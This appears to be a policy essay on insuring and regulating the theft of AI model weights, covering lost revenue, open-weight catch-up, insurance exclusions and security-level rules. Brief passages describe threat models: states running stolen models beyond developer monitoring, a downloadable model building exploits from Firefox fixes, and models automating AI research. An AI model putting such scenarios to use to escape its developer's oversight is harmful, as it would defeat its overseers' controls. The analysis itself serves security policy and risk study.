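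Suppose a published copy of the weights costs Anthropic 5% of its sales for three months. Anthropic would lose 0.05 × $6.75 billion a month × 3 months ≈ $1 billion in revenue. If it saved half of that by not having to serve those customers, its net loss would be about $500 million. It might save less, because it has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and has to pay for much of that capacity whether or not customers use it.

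### How quickly the commercial value falls

Unlike a gold coin in a safe, which keeps its value for years, a model starts to lose commercial value as soon as rivals catch up, and some of those rivals are free to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the gap was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Several earlier open-weight models were between two and six months behind at release.

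Other estimates of the lead are longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lead of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

A simple model shows what this means for an insured value. Suppose a new model earns its owner $400 million a month more profit than it would if an equally good model were free to download. This advantage shrinks in a straight line and reaches zero when the open-weight models catch up. The profit still to come is then:

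remaining value = M × L ÷ 2 × (1 − t ÷ L)²

M is the extra monthly profit at release, L is the lead in months and t is the model's age in months. The $400 million is invented. The three leads in the table roughly match the three measures above.

| Age of the model | Remaining value, 3-month lead | Remaining value, 4-month lead | Remaining value, 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $600 million | $800 million | $1,800 million |
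| 1 month | $270 million | $450 million | $1,420 million |
| 2 months | $70 million | $200 million | $1,090 million |
| 3 months | $0 | $50 million | $800 million |
| 6 months | $0 | $0 | $200 million |

These sums are the most the owner could lose if a thief published the weights and ended the advantage at once. With a three-month lead, more than half the value is gone after one month. A limit set once a year would be wrong for most of the year.

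The store as a whole still has value after three months because the developer keeps adding new models. Its most valuable model may be unreleased. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so an unreleased model probably has a longer lead than the published comparisons suggest.

The straight line is also too smooth, because the advantage may hold steady for weeks and then drop on the day a rival publishes its weights. The advantage also depends on price. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched the model in October at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that it scored 55 on an independent index where Opus scored 58.

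Closed models keep earning money after an open-weight model has matched them because customers pay for reliable service, support and enough computers to answer quickly. A thief who copies the weights gets none of these, so it makes sense to leave that income out of the value of the weights.

### What a thief would gain

Most commercial thieves would gain little more than the stolen model's lead over slightly older ones, which they could download for free. A rival company could also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A company that can get much of the benefit through distillation has less reason to pay for a break-in.

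A stolen model also needs expensive computers to run, and a seller would have trouble finding buyers willing to take the legal risk. The weights may therefore be worth much less to an ordinary criminal than the owner stands to lose. Britain's ten-to-one rule is usually explained by the same assumption about jewellery, that it is worth much less to a thief than to its owner.

A state may value the weights more than their owner does. It could run the model without the developer monitoring or blocking its use, and study it for weaknesses to exploit against the companies and governments that rely on it. Neither benefit has a market price, but the insurer would still need a rough figure, because in the expected-loss model the thief's gain affects how often attacks happen. If a copy would sell for even $5 million, a store with an effort score of $1 million is worth attacking.

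### Harm to other people

In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also said that insurers may lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning covers every kind of disaster, not only misuse of stolen weights. It also isn't an estimate of the likely loss, because companies describe risks broadly in such filings to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

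An earlier theft of files gives some idea of the scale. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The agency still had its own copies. Other attackers built one of the tools into NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. Almost all of that loss fell on companies uninvolved in the original theft.

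A developer's liability insurance would help people harmed by a stolen model only if the developer owed them money. A court would have to decide that poor security made the developer responsible for crimes that other people committed, and it is hard to predict how often courts would. The developer also can't pay more than it owns.

A model loses commercial value when better rivals appear, but it may remain just as dangerous, because its usefulness to a criminal depends on how it compares with the victims' defences. A model that can break into hospital networks in January can still do so in June if the hospitals haven't improved their security, even if its paying customers have all switched to a better one. The danger can even grow as criminals learn new ways to use the model and computers get cheaper.

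There is some evidence that a model needn't be the best to be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

The extra harm from a particular theft may fall, because stealing a model adds little once criminals can download an equally capable one. But the three-month gap is an average over many abilities. An open-weight model could match a closed one at programming and still contain much less information about making a biological weapon. An insurer or regulator would therefore have to compare the dangerous abilities separately.

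### What insurers offered in 2026

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigators, data restoration, income lost while systems are down, and claims from people whose data leaked. Standard policies have generally excluded the value of the policyholder's own trade secrets, and no insurer appears to advertise cover for the value of stolen weights. If someone secretly copies the weights, the developer's systems keep running and no data needs restoring, so the developer might recover little more than the investigators' fees.

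Insurers have thought more about the losses AI can cause than about the theft of AI models. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, none of which was the theft of a model. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) lists them as fraud with faked voices or video, data breaches, faulty output that harms somebody else, and an outage at an AI provider.

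Many liability insurers are removing cover for AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies by November. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, says insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it. She also says most companies have no AI-specific policy, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*.

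Such an exclusion would be hard to apply to stolen weights. If thieves steal a model through an ordinary software flaw and use it to attack a hospital, the hospital's loss comes partly from bad network security and partly from AI. The developer would blame the network security to get the loss covered, while its insurer would blame the model to exclude it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how broadly the new exclusions apply.

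Cyber insurance may not cover theft by a state. Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cyber cover, has required new and renewed standalone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. At a minimum, they must exclude attacks that seriously impair a country's security or its ability to function. Copying a developer's weights would probably do neither. But some of the market's template clauses exclude every loss from a state's cyber operation. A developer whose policy includes one of these clauses could pay for SL4 protection, which is meant to stop state agencies, and still be uninsured if such an agency stole the weights.

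The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which can be difficult. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya malware attack. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war by Russia. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023.

Specialist AI insurance is growing from a small base. The start-up Harbor raised $10 million in 2026 to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures AI agents and tests them against its own security standard, AIUC-1. German insurers developed rules for safes in a similar way, but its insurance covers mistakes by AI agents, not theft of the model behind them.

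The largest limits are hard to establish because companies rarely publish their policies. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

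| Sum | Rough size | Likely cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training again | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Some, if the thief destroys the data |
| Lost income | Nothing to $1.8 billion in the examples | Little or none after a copy |
| Worth to the thief | Unknown | None, since the owner doesn't lose it |
| Harm to third parties | $10 billion for NotPetya, possibly far more | Only what the developer owes, less exclusions |

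If a $300 million limit applied in full, it would cover 60% of the $500 million in lost income in the earlier example and 3% of the damage from NotPetya.

### Whether insurers could enforce security

Insurers reward businesses for protecting their safes. In Germany, a business with a Grade III safe can double its insured cash limit by installing an alarm. Insurers could similarly charge AI developers lower premiums for protecting their model weights. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $500 million and has a 4% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Security measures that cut the chance to 1% would reduce the expected loss to $5 million, and an insurer could pass the $15 million saving on to the developer.

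An uninsured developer would save just as much from security measures on average, but it might not take them, because in most years nothing goes wrong and they look like a waste of money. A premium turns a rare loss into a yearly bill. An insurer that inspects several stores can also see which measures work, and it can refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixes a fault. But if the premium didn't depend on security, insurance would weaken the developer's incentive to improve it, since the developer would pay for the protection while the insurer got the benefit.

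The main difficulty is that very few companies have weights this valuable. Suppose an insurer covers ten developers for $5 billion each, and each has a 1% chance of a theft each year. The insurer would need $500 million a year in premiums just to cover the expected claims. In about 90% of years it would pay nothing. In the other years it would owe at least ten years' premiums at once, and more if a single software flaw let thieves into several stores.

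The insurer couldn't check its prices against experience either. Ten developers over five years give 50 developer-years of records. If each developer's yearly chance of a theft were 1%, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in that time. If it were 3%, the chance would still be 22%. The insurer therefore couldn't tell from a clean record whether the right premium was $50 million or $150 million for each developer. Thefts that nobody notices would make the record even less useful.

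Commercial losses may also be too small to justify the protection that the public needs. Anthropic delayed the start of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Under the simple model with a three-month lead, releasing a month late would reduce a new AI model's value from $600 million to $270 million. A premium saving of $15 million a year would take 22 years to make up the difference. These numbers are invented, but the owner's commercial losses alone can't easily explain such a delay. Anthropic presumably also considered its reputation, its own safety commitments and the harm to others, none of which an ordinary theft policy would price.

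*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on advanced AI, distinguishes whether insurers could reduce harm in a given industry from whether conditions allow them to do it. It also warns that government backstops, in which the state pays for losses above a certain level, would need careful design. A backstop would make the largest losses insurable, but if it were free, developers and insurers would have less reason to prevent them.

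The American nuclear industry is a precedent for insuring a few companies against very large accidents. Each power station's owner has to buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all reactor owners have to contribute. Every owner therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, though they compete more fiercely than nuclear operators and might not want rivals to inspect their security.

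Not all proposals to expand the AI insurance market aim to protect model weights. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) suggests four government measures, mainly so that more companies will adopt AI. Such a market could grow quickly without any insurer inspecting how weights are stored.

### A limit as a rule

A government could also set limits without any insurance, by banning developers from keeping a model above a stated level of danger in a store below a stated grade. Germany already regulates guns this way, requiring owners to keep them in a unit of at least grade 0. A cheap hunting rifle needs the same protection as an expensive one because the requirement is based on what a thief could do with it.

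For weights, a rule might look like this invented example, which uses RAND's security levels.

| What a thief could do with the model | Lowest permitted store |
|---|---|
| Nothing that downloadable models don't already allow | No minimum |
| Carry out cyberattacks beyond downloadable models | SL3 |
| Get substantial help with a weapon that could kill thousands | SL4 |
| Run most AI research without human help | SL5 |

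The regulator would only have to rank the dangers and decide which attackers each store must stop, without putting a price on a biological attack. The rule would protect people who have no contract with the developer and apply whether or not the developer had insurance.

Some developers already match security levels to model capabilities voluntarily. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly SL2 for several kinds of dangerous model and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. But a developer can change its own framework, and a company that falls behind its rivals has a reason to do so.

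A legal rule would be harder to apply to weights than to cash. A shopkeeper with too much money in the safe can take some to the bank, but a developer can't remove half of a model's danger from storage. If tests show that a finished model is more dangerous than expected, the developer has to improve the storage quickly, move the weights somewhere better or delete them. Thieves can also copy the weights before training ends and the full tests begin. The developer would therefore have to predict the danger and prepare the storage before training starts, as Anthropic did when it delayed its new model.

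The SL5 requirement could also act as a ban. The plan for SL5 aims at 2028 or 2029, and until somebody builds a store that meets it, nobody could lawfully keep a model that needed one. People who want slower AI development might welcome that. Developers would object that a competitor in a country without the rule could train the same model and guard it less well.

Developers would also have a reason to test less thoroughly, since a dangerous result would mean paying for a stronger store. An outside laboratory grades a safe, and the owner can count the cash. A rule for weights would need outsiders to test both the store and the model, and to test both again as attackers improve. A store that met SL4 in January might no longer meet it in December, and the developer would be breaking the rule without having changed anything.
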